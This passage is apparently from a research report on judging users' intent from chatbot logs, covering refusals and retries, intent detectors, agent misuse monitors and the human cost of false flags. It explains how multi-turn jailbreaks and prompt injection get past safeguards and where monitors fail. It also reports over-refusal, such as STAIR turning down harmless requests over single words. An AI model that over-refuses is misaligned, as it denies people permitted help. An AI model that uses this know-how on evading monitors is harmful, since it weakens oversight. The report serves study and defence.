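Escalation is three times as common after a refusal as after an answer. The table compares people who were refused with people who weren't, and Kireyev had no information about what either group wanted, so 3 is not the likelihood ratio for a harmful aim. The refusal may have provoked some of the escalation, and people who were already testing the model's limits may also have been more likely to be refused.

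In total, about 9% of the refusals led to a retry or an escalation in the next message. This surely undercounts the people who tried again, because some would have done so in a new chat. Earlier work on WildChat found that people who revise story prompts usually start a new chat to do it, and Kireyev's data also suggest this. When he matched refused prompts with similar ones that the model had answered, 77% to 84% of the pairs in his three largest samples came from the same internet address.

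Others switch to another company's chatbot. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, one participant went to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. This would look like giving up in OpenAI's logs and like a first request in Google's. Other participants came to accept the refusal or stopped using the system. Stopping after a refusal is therefore only weak evidence that someone has dropped the idea, just as a retry is only weak evidence that the idea was harmful.

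### How models respond to different follow-ups

The content of the second message matters. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone with an innocent purpose makes a request that looks harmful and then continues the conversation. In their example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, gets a refusal and explains that the request is for a marketing course.

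The researchers took 398 harmful-looking requests from an existing benchmark and paired each with an innocent purpose adapted from contexts that human annotators had already assessed. They built 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 turns and ran them with 14 models. A script set the type of each follow-up, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the user's words.

To measure how helpful the answers were, they made a checklist for each request, with an average of 18 pieces of information that would serve the innocent purpose. They removed items that could help somebody do harm. The score is the share of the checklist that an answer covered. The table gives the effect of each follow-up on that share, in percentage points above or below the model's average answer:

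| Follow-up | What the simulated user does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Explains the innocent purpose without asking again | +16.4 |
| Re-asking | Asks again and makes the innocent purpose clear | +14.9 |
| Context switching | Asks a related question that serves the same purpose | +8.6 |
| Pushback | Objects to the refusal | −7.1, measured together with rephrasing |
| Rephrasing | Asks the same thing in different words | −7.1, measured together with pushback |
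| Delaying | Says something like "let me think" | −14.9 |
| Acknowledgement | Says something like "I see" | −16.1 |

Zheng and colleagues interpret the last two results as a sign that models become more cautious when users disengage. A simpler explanation is that "I see" doesn't ask for anything, so a reply to it needs little new information.

Over whole conversations, too, clarifying helped more than merely insisting. The models' first answers covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist. By the end of conversations with at least one clarification, they had covered 37.0% to 75.2%. Conversations with only pushback, rephrasing and filler reached 15.3% to 49.6%. Each extra clarifying message added about 10 points, regardless of how helpful the first answer had been.

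Stating the innocent purpose in the first message also helped. The models then covered between 25.2% and 72.1% of the checklist in one answer. They evidently had the information, so much of their initial unhelpfulness came from uncertainty about the purpose.

The number of retries in a log partly measures how well a person explains themselves. A user who gives her reason at once may need only one more message, while someone with the same reason who complains and rewords might still be trying after five, and his record would look worse.

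The experiment also shows that a harmful-looking answer isn't a reliable sign of a harmful user. All the simulated users had innocent purposes. A language model scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant that the reply contained prohibited content. Among conversations with clarifications, the share with at least one reply scoring 4 or more ranged from 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 67.2% for Qwen3-32B.

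The experiment's main limitation is that its users were simulated and designed to be harmless, so the results describe how models respond to different messages but can't show which messages harmful people send. A person who lied about taking a marketing course could write the same words as the simulated student and would presumably get the same answer. The simulation may not even capture how harmless people behave, because the researchers set how often each type of follow-up occurred. Human raters judged 82% of the simulated messages natural by majority vote, but they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

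### One refused request and three second messages

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "How do I find out where someone lives now?" and the model refuses. People ask this to post wedding invitations, to deliver court papers, or to find a former partner who has moved to get away from them. What would each of three possible second messages add to the evidence of the user's intent?

In the first version, the user adds context: "I have a small claims case against her and the court papers came back." An honest person would ordinarily write something like this, but a dishonest person could too. The detail is useful mainly because someone could check it against court records, which exist outside the chat.

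In the second version, the user rewords the request as "How can I get a person's current address?" The rewording adds no information about the purpose. The wedding host, the claimant and the former partner could all send it, so without data on how often each of them does, the likelihood ratio should stay close to 1.

In the third version, the user conceals his purpose: "She's an old friend and I want to surprise her." On its own, this message looks as innocent as the one about the court papers. An investigator can see the concealment only by comparing the message with something else, such as a chat from an hour earlier in which the same user wrote that his former girlfriend had moved so that he couldn't find her. A detector that scored each whole conversation separately would still miss the contradiction.

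Some invented numbers show how much depends on checking. Of every 100 harmless users who get this refusal, suppose 30 give an innocent reason, and 2 of those reasons are false. Of every 100 harmful users, suppose 24 give an innocent reason, and 20 of those are false. The likelihood ratios are then:

- 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8, for an innocent reason that nobody has checked
- 20 ÷ 2, or 10, for a reason that turns out to be false
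- 4 ÷ 28, or about 0.14, for a reason that turns out to be true

Before anyone checks, the explanation barely matters. Afterwards it can count heavily for or against the user.

Even a proven lie can have an innocent explanation. A woman searching for her birth mother might say she is looking for an old friend because the truth is private. People who have learned that chatbots respond better when given a reason may also invent one for convenience. In the case of the former girlfriend, the main reason for concern is the man's earlier message about why she moved, which would be alarming even if he had never tried again. The lie mainly adds to that concern by suggesting that he knew his real purpose was unacceptable.

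### Do harmful users retry more often than harmless ones?

No published study appears to compare how often people known to be malicious and people known to be benign retry after a refusal, so the likelihood ratio for retrying is unmeasured. Kireyev observed real users but didn't know their aims. Zheng and colleagues invented their users and gave them all innocent aims. They describe their benchmark as the complement of tests in which a malicious user tries to wear down a model's safeguards. If the attackers in those tests are simulated, the tests can't supply the missing comparison either, because their designers decide how persistent the attackers are.

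If 9% of harmless users retried or escalated in their next message, as in Kireyev's sample overall, harmful users could be at most about 11 times as likely to do so (1 ÷ 0.09), and only if every one of them did. With one harmful user for every 1,000 harmless ones, even that ratio would mean that a user who retried or escalated had only about a 1% probability of a harmful aim. But the harmless rate could be higher or lower than 9%, because the sample contains an unknown number of harmful users and misses retries in new chats.

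The ratio could also be below 1. Someone planning a crime may take a refusal as a warning that the company is watching, and stop asking or switch to a model on their own computer. A novelist who is refused a murder scene has no such worry and may keep arguing with the model.

A useful study would compare harmful and harmless users of the same service who had been refused similar requests, and follow them across separate conversations. It would also need evidence of their aims from outside the chats, such as the outcome of a police investigation. Labels from the company's reviewers could easily bias the result. If reviewers had judged some users malicious partly because they kept trying, the study would find that malicious users keep trying, whether or not that was true.

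## How well can software detect harmful intent in a conversation?

Companies that search their records for abuse have far more conversations than people could read, so they screen them with software first. A detector is a program, usually a language model, that takes a message or a whole conversation and returns a label or score. Published detectors do well on the tests their makers chose. But many of the labels in those tests record whether a text breaks a policy, or what a simulated user was told to do, and neither is quite the same as what a real person intended.

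### From a score to a flag

*Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a detector for reviewing logs. It takes a user's request, with or without the model's response, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of the 14 categories of harm in its policy. A company chooses a threshold, and the software flags anything that scores above it.

The threshold score for flagging a conversation determines which mistakes the detector makes. Suppose a detector gives 0.62 to a frightened tenant who asks how fast a fire would spread through her building, 0.70 to a man who asks the same thing because he means to burn the building down, and 0.97 to someone who announces a plan. A threshold of 0.6 flags all three, and raising it to 0.9 clears the tenant but also misses the arsonist. No threshold reliably separates those two people, because the detector has little information beyond their wording.

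Researchers often limit the share of harmless items that a detector may flag (the false-positive rate) and measure the share of harmful items it catches. With a limit of 5%, Iris caught 93.2% of the harmful responses but only 78.6% of the harmful requests. The next-best detectors caught 65.7% of the responses and 66.1% of the requests. Iris probably did better on responses because dangerous material is visible in an answer, while a request may not make its purpose clear.

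Some detectors write out a verdict instead of a score. A company can still derive a score from the probability of each verdict, but these scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also causes the detector to miss many real violations.

### When every message looks harmless

A detector that scores each message separately will miss a harmful task that somebody has split into harmless parts. For example, asking which school serves a certain street is harmless, and so is asking for a firm letter to a neighbour about noise. The detector has to analyse both requests together to identify that the letter is turning into a threat.

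*AgentHazard* (2026) tested guard models (small classifiers that screen what goes into or out of a larger model) on harmful computer tasks divided into steps. None flagged more than 5% of the tasks after seeing only the first step. The best of them, Llama Guard 3, flagged 4.1% after one step, 11.6% after two, 22.0% after three and 27.0% after seeing every step.

### How TRACE compares two readings of a conversation

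Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a chatbot to assess the whole conversation before each reply. Their aim was to stop jailbreaks, attempts to make a model produce something it should withhold, when the user spreads the attempt over several messages. The model writes an assessment that the user doesn't see:

1. It lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 cues.
2. It makes the best case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
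3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It acts on the score. At 1 or 2 it answers fully, at 3 it answers in general terms, and at 4 or 5 it declines.

The cues fall into four families:

| Family | Cues |
|---|---|
| Social engineering | Building rapport, emotional pressure, claims of authority, academic pretext |
| Structure of the conversation | Gradual escalation, splitting a task, approaching a target through a related subject |
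| Reframing | Fictional or hypothetical framing, presenting the request as routine |
| Evasion | Exploiting earlier refusals or concessions, concealing the meaning |

Honest people do many of these things. Novelists write fiction, and nurses mention their profession when they ask about overdoses. The instructions therefore limit when the model may mark a cue. A claim of authority counts only if the user is using it as leverage. Academic pretext counts only if the research framing makes a worrying request seem acceptable and the information would be just as useful to someone with a harmful aim. Under this rule, the model should not mark academic pretext when a student mentions her coursework while asking how a historical epidemic spread, because her question is acceptable without it. The model could still mark it when a virologist has a real need for dangerous detail, since an attacker could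 use the same detail.

The instructions are stricter about persistence. If the user keeps rewording the same request after consistent refusals, the model should treat this as a "strong adversarial signal", even if the latest version is milder. Harmless users also rephrase after refusals, so this instruction may give persistence too much weight.

The difference between a risk score of 3 and 4 depends on whether a natural, helpful answer would contain harmful material. TRACE's score therefore combines judgements about the user's aim and the danger of the answer, so a 4 in a log wouldn't measure intent alone.

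To train the model, Miah and colleagues collected 4,000 hostile conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 on sensitive subjects with harmless aims. Attack programs produced the hostile ones, with a language model playing a user who pursues one of 300 harmful goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled all three kinds. The researchers kept 120 of the goals for testing and ran seven attack programs against the trained model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested it on two sets of harmless prompts:

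| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without a defence | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| STAIR, the strongest rival | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR also reasons before it answers, but it often reacted to a request's subject or to a single word in it. It refused to say where someone could "score decent sushi for free", and it turned down a composer who wanted a theme for an erotic film. TRACE rated the innocent reading of the composer's request at 8 and the hostile reading at 3, and helped with the music. Between 1.7% and 21.7% of attacks on TRACE got through, depending on the program. The same training worked about as well on a second model, Qwen3-8B.

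In the attack conversations, TRACE marked at least one cue in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In ordinary conversations, the rate stayed near zero throughout. But the comparison may have been easy, because the ordinary conversations in the training data were about non-sensitive subjects and those in the test may have been similar. The harmless prompts do include sensitive subjects, but they were tested as single prompts, not conversations. So the results don't show how TRACE would treat a novelist who spends seven turns narrowing down a murder scene and is refused twice.

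### When a monitor should raise the alarm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests detectors on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts, built for the study, of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and file access. The transcripts cover two threats. In the first, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In the second, called prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email. The user may then be the victim, so a log of an agent doing harm does not always show what its user wanted.

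For the split tasks, the researchers took 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of requests from an earlier dataset. Gemma 4, a language model, wrote the agent's side and simulated the results of its tools. A harder version mixed harmless requests into the harmful sequences. The researchers also made 1,644 "refusal twins", which copy a harmful conversation up to a certain point and end with the agent refusing. The agent obeys the planted instruction in 1,881 of the prompt-injection transcripts, and in another 947 it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task.

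Most tests count a flag anywhere in a harmful conversation as a success. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the flag came at the right time. They defined a harm window that runs from when the agent first commits to a harmful action to when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts an email designed to collect employees' passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and passes stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag at message 14 is early, because a draft alone harms nobody. A first flag between messages 25 and 68 is timely, and one at message 71 is too late.

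They compared 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen prompted a general language model in different ways to rate suspicion from 1 to 10, and the other three used ready-made guard models. The table shows results for four of the prompted monitors, all run on Gemma 4. For the two middle columns, false positives were limited to 10%. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

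| What the monitor judged | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: caught at any time | Split tasks: first flag in the window | Prompt injection: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| The intent of the tasks, over the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| The agent's current action, in light of the conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
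| Quotations that a first step picked out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks was the best at catching split tasks but almost useless against prompt injection. A likely reason is that the harmless injection transcripts contain the same planted instruction as the harmful ones, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction can't distinguish agents that obeyed it from agents that didn't.

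Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best threshold on the test data. When they chose it on separate data, the share of split tasks with a timely flag fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

An early flag is a nuisance for a company that doesn't want to interrupt its customers' agents. It could help someone trying to infer what a user wants, if it is right, but it rests on less evidence. When the researchers inspected a sample of 21 early flags, many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came after a stretch of conversation with nothing harmful in it.

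In each refusal twin, the user makes exactly the same requests as in the harmful original until the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the twins on most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. That is correct if a flag is supposed to mean that the system did harm, but if it is supposed to mean that the user wants to do harm, the monitor should flag both conversations. An investigator who finds a high score in a log therefore needs to know whether it measures the user's intent or the harm the system did. The intent monitor gave the refusal messages themselves average scores between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 on all but one of the models.

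Pramod and colleagues caution against treating the high AUC figures as proof that these monitors are ready to control real traffic.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

Another approach is to make sure the answer is safe instead of guessing what the user wants. Researchers at OpenAI proposed this for dual-use requests, which can serve either legitimate or harmful purposes depending on who makes them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but the wording changed the model's estimate of the user's intent.

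Their alternative, called safe completion, rewards a model during training for the quality of its answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. A detailed, dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0.9 × 0 = 0. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so its reward is low. The model learns to give as much help as it safely can. For example, if a user asks how car thieves work, it may give a broad overview of well-known methods but no instructions.

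The researchers still needed to classify intent in order to report their results. They had a language model read each conversation up to the user's last message and assign one of three levels:

- 0, definitely benign
- 1, unclear, including dual-use requests
- 2, definitely malicious

They concede that intent can be "relatively subjective" and that their classifier labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

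On about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the training. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of another model that differed only in the type of safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the others. Outside reviewers, who saw 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour but not OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's in 30%.

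If someone says they want to blow up a building, the policy still requires the model to refuse even general information that it would give to others. But many requests come with no stated aim, and for those the method removes the need to guess one. It may also lead the model to refuse less often, which would leave fewer refusals in its logs and so fewer retries to interpret.

Answers that are harmless individually can together help someone do harm. For example, a person applying for jobs under a false identity may need only a cover letter and some help with interview questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that a company also has to consider the user's history. Using each user's most suspicious messages together, instead of scoring messages separately, raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the stronger of two models. False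 positives still rose sharply when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's activity. Judging each answer limits the harmful help a model gives, but a company that wants to find the fraudulent applicant has to infer the person's aim from a pattern of requests.

### What the labels mean

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) proposes separate labels for intent and content. Someone who asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a coworker shows an intent to harass, even if the chatbot refuses. A request to summarize a forum thread, however, may return harassing content without any such intent. Under this scheme, the refusal twins would have harmful intent but no harmful content, which would largely resolve the dispute over whether to flag them.

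Many test sets avoid having to infer a user's intent by assigning it in advance. In *Conf-Guard* (2026), for example, a language model receives a malicious objective, plays the user and labels its own messages as benign or malicious. The objective is known with certainty, unlike a real user's. But the simulated user never hesitates, loses interest or gets angry and calms down. A detector might therefore score well by learning how attack programs write, and real offenders may write differently.

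Other test sets rely on people's judgement. For *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), annotators inferred the intent behind 1,275 prompts that a classifier had found hard, and labelled each one safe or harmful. Annotators who labelled the same prompts agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The new labels matched those in the original dataset for only 72% of prompts, and most of the mismatches were among prompts written to disguise their purpose. A detector that reproduced one set of labels perfectly would therefore score only 72% against the other. Agreement should be higher on ordinary prompts.

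Two trained graduate students who checked 200 of TRACE's labels agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.92 on whether to allow, caution or decline. That version of kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. The sample also mixed ordinary chats with the output of attack programs, which should be easier to tell apart than Ferrao and colleagues' borderline prompts.

Agreement also depends heavily on the type of harm. Berlin and Swanda gave human annotators and language models the same long definitions of three categories and counted how often a panel of three failed to agree unanimously on intent:

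| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Some of the disagreement came from the non-violent crime category itself, which covers everything from copyright infringement to making drugs. Where most annotators disagreed with most models, Berlin and Swanda found that the annotators had often chosen a neighbouring category. Others had reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target. The models applied the definitions more consistently, which is useful for a company that wants to apply one policy everywhere. That doesn't make them better at identifying what the user wanted, since three models can make the same mistake.

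Even perfect agreement among annotators would show only that they draw the same conclusion from the same words. They could all label the frightened tenant's question as malicious and be wrong about her. In none of these test sets were the labels checked against what a real user went on to do.

### Tests on real conversations

The share of harmless users a detector flags can depend on the wording of the benchmark used to set its threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested several detectors on about 1,000 real conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared, after removing any with known unsafe keywords. The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful cases in their own benchmark. One detector flagged 11.6% of the real conversations, but 20.0% when they reset its threshold using a paraphrased version of the benchmark.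 Two other detectors flagged none with either version.

The largest deployment had a much lower rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that ran on real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. A first check that used little compute sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. These figures include correct flags as well as mistakes, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of queries. They don't measure how much harmful traffic the system missed.

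Finding the cases a detector missed requires reading conversations it didn't flag. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) did this for a mental-health chatbot whose classifier looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which is a different task from detecting intent to hurt others. Across 20,000 real sessions, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. They also read a random sample of 600 conversations and found relevant content in six (1%).

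A random sample is a good way to find cases that every automated check has missed, but it works poorly for rare aims. If one user in 1,000 had a harmful aim, a sample of 600 users would more often than not include none of them. The clinicians were also looking for signs that appeared in the text, whereas a person planning a crime may never mention it.

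## How often would a warning be wrong, and what does an error cost?

If a harmful aim is rare enough, even a very accurate detector will be wrong about most of the people it flags. There are so many harmless users that a tiny error rate among them can produce far more flags than there are harmful users.

### A detector with a billion users

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the arithmetic. A chatbot has one billion users, somewhat more than the 800 million a week that *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports for OpenAI. One user in 100,000 is planning violence (the base rate). A detector flags 99% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else.

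1. There are 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000 planners, and the detector flags 9,900 of them.
2. The other 999,990,000 users aren't planning violence, but the detector flags 0.1% of them, or 999,990 people.
3. The precision, the share of flagged users who really are planning violence, is 9,900 ÷ (9,900 + 999,990), or 0.98%.

About 99 in every 100 flagged users are therefore false positives, but a flag still raises the probability that a user has a violent plan from 0.001% to about 1%. A probability of about 1% might justify reading the conversation, but it would hardly justify an arrest.

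The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 999,990 | 0.98% |
| 1 user in 10,000 is a planner | 99,000 | 999,900 | 9.0% |
| 1 user in 1,000,000 is a planner | 990 | 999,999 | 0.10% |
| The detector flags 0.01% of harmless users | 9,900 | 99,999 | 9.0% |
| The detector flags 0.001% of harmless users | 9,900 | 10,000 | 49.7% |
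| The detector catches only half of the planners | 5,000 | 999,990 | 0.50% |

A base rate ten times higher would improve precision about as much as a false-positive rate ten times lower. But the number of people wrongly flagged would stay at about a million whatever the base rate. Only a lower false-positive rate would reduce that number, and it is also the rate a company can influence. Catching more planners would barely improve precision, which would be only 0.99% even if the detector caught all 10,000.

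A false-positive rate of 0.1% isn't especially pessimistic. Anthropic's two-stage classifier flagged 0.05% of queries in real traffic, but one user may send thousands of queries.

Many American school districts use Gaggle, a program that scans what students write on school accounts. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that the district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months, and that officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. A precision of roughly a third is much better than 1%, probably because Gaggle also looks for self-harm and bullying, which are far more common than plans to kill. According to AP News' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025), Gaggle's employees check each item before the company alerts a school, so most of the Lawrence alerts were non-issues even after a person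 had reviewed them.

### When a second signal helps

A second signal can greatly raise precision if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose the company checks every flagged user for another warning sign, which it finds for 90% of planners and 1% of harmless users. Of the 9,900 planners, 8,910 remain flagged, along with about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless users. Precision rises from 1% to 47%, but the company now misses 990 planners whom the detector had caught.

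The best candidates for a second signal come from outside the chat. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that judging a threat involves finding out where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they seem to have the means to act. Whether a user owns a gun, for example, doesn't depend on whether a detector misread their short story. But these signals aren't completely independent of the chat, because a thriller writer may also post about weapons on other platforms.

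Five flagged versions of one request are weaker evidence than five independent flags, because whatever set off the detector the first time is probably still present in the other four versions. Suppose a novelist asks for a murder scene, the detector flags it, and she rewords the request four times, drawing a flag each time. In the example above, one flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. Anyone who treated her five flags as independent would multiply five of these ratios, get about 950 trillion, and conclude that she was almost certainly planning a murder.

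A more realistic calculation starts from users whose first version the detector has already flagged. Suppose it also flags all four rewordings for 90% of the planners and 80% of the harmless users, and both groups reword equally often. Together, the four extra flags multiply the odds that a user is a planner by 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125, which raises precision from 0.98% to 1.10%.

Human review can have the same problem. In 2021, Google's software flagged a photo that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler's infection for a doctor. According to *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a New York Times report, a human moderator would have looked at the photo before Google reported him. The moderator presumably had no information about the medical reason either, and so repeated the software's mistake.

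### What false positives have cost people

The father lost his Google account, and the San Francisco police investigated him, using search warrants for Google and his internet provider. Google had also reported a father in Houston. Police in both cities quickly cleared the men. But according to the digital-rights group EFF, Google refused to restore the San Francisco father's account even after he sent it the police finding. Google now reviews appeals in such cases up to twice and restores the account if one succeeds.

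It isn't clear how common such mistakes are. In 2021 Google made more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). Most of these decisions may well have been right, but if only one closure in 1,000 was a mistake, about 270 people wrongly lost their accounts.

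People can also lose personal records when their chatbot accounts are closed. In November 2026, a number of ChatGPT users complained of sudden closures, and some said they could no longer reach their saved chats, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026), which describes the reports as unverified. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026), mentions lost notes and diaries, and a subscriber who said OpenAI had rejected his appeal after about an hour. OpenAI hadn't given a general explanation. Some closures may have been related to shared accounts or location rules, so they can't be counted as mistakes about intent, but someone banned by mistake would lose the same kinds of records.

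Police action is much more serious, but clear cases of a harmless person reported over an AI chat are hard to find. The closest seems to be an April 2026 case described in Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*. A 37-year-old man had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI alerted the French authorities, and RAID, an elite police unit, arrested him. Officers found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, but he had a psychiatric history and was hospitalised against his will.

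The alert was apparently wrong as a warning that an attack was being prepared, though it may have correctly indicated that somebody needed help. The police could not have known beforehand that he was unarmed.

In a Florida case from October 2026 that is still open, police arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chats and an employee judged the threat credible, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Anthropic hadn't confirmed this, according to *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The sheriff says she admitted using Claude like a "diary". People write in diaries about things they never mean to do, but also about real plans. She is charged with making a written threat, and nobody has shown that the flag was a mistake.

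School monitoring has produced clearer examples of what an alert can lead to. In Tennessee in 2023, classmates teased a 13-year-old girl by calling her Mexican, and she replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The monitoring software, Gaggle, flagged the joke, and police arrested her the same morning. Her family says officers strip-searched her and kept her from her parents until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her mother told Lurye that the software had picked up "random words" without the context. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment", but state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left the school little room to do that.

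Alerts can also lead to forced treatment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, roughly one for every seven alerts. Some of these may have saved a child's life, but Lurye quotes a lawyer who says many children remember such an examination as traumatic.

In the worst case, an encounter with police is fatal. OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) describes a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who became delusional about a ChatGPT persona and threatened OpenAI's staff. Police shot and killed him during a violent episode. His death isn't known to have followed a report by OpenAI, and he may have been dangerous. But a company that sends police to someone in a similar state has to consider that the person could be killed.

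Monitoring can also harm people who are never flagged. A student in Oklahoma told AP News that after she learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. If chatbot users react in the same ways, monitoring will drive away some people who need help, and some of the people the company most wants to find will evade it.

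### Who gets flagged more often

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is an average, and some people will be wrongly flagged more often than others. If the errors were random, someone with 100 harmless conversations a year would have about a 10% chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, a crime writer may be flagged several times, while someone who asks only for recipes is never flagged.

In the billion-user example, suppose a million users write thrillers, and the detector flags 5% of the harmless thriller writers. If thriller writers are as likely as other users to be planning violence, ten of them are, and the detector flags those ten along with about 50,000 harmless writers. A flag on a thriller writer is right about once in 5,000 cases, compared with once in 100 for users overall. A reviewer who relied on the overall figure would be far too suspicious of flagged thriller writers.

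AP News reports that Gaggle flagged about 10% of students in the Vancouver district in a year, but about one in four at its school for the arts. One flagged arts student had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Creative work probably explains some of the gap, but the figures include correct alerts as well as false ones, and the arts students might have been more distressed or have written more. In Lawrence, more than 200 of the roughly 1,200 alerts were false alarms about homework, and Gaggle wrongly flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity.

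For other groups, the evidence consists of individual cases:

- **Security and safety researchers.** Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that researchers cause false positives when they invent credible threats to test a chatbot. One of the people who lost a ChatGPT account in November 2026 said he belonged to OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme, but he suspected that his use of a VPN was the cause.
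- **People in distress.** Lurye interviewed a student whom Gaggle had flagged for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". The Vancouver alerts also exposed at least six students who had written about being gay or transgender or about their gender identity.
- **Abuse survivors.** A Vancouver student set off an alert by asking a search engine, "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" This was a good reason to offer her help. A detector built to find violent people might flag the same question because of its subject.

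These figures don't cover clinicians, and AP didn't break them down by dialect or language, but differences seem likely there too. A poison specialist asks about lethal doses as part of her job, and a detector trained mostly on standard English may misread slang or a literal translation of an idiom. To measure the differences, a company would need to compare how often its detector flags people in each group who are known to be harmless. Comparing raw flag rates isn't enough, because a group such as distressed people may be flagged more often both by mistake and because more of them need help.

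### What a missed plan can cost

The case for accepting some false alarms is that missed threats can kill people. A soldier asked ChatGPT about explosives five days before he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025. He shot himself as the vehicle exploded, and the blast injured seven bystanders. OpenAI found the chats only after police identified him. OpenAI also flagged and banned another user's account but didn't tell the police, and that user later killed eight people in British Columbia.

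Human reviewers can also clear someone too readily. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman who says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and restored it the next day after a human review. She alleges the account included a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and logs that named his targets. She would have to prove these claims in court.

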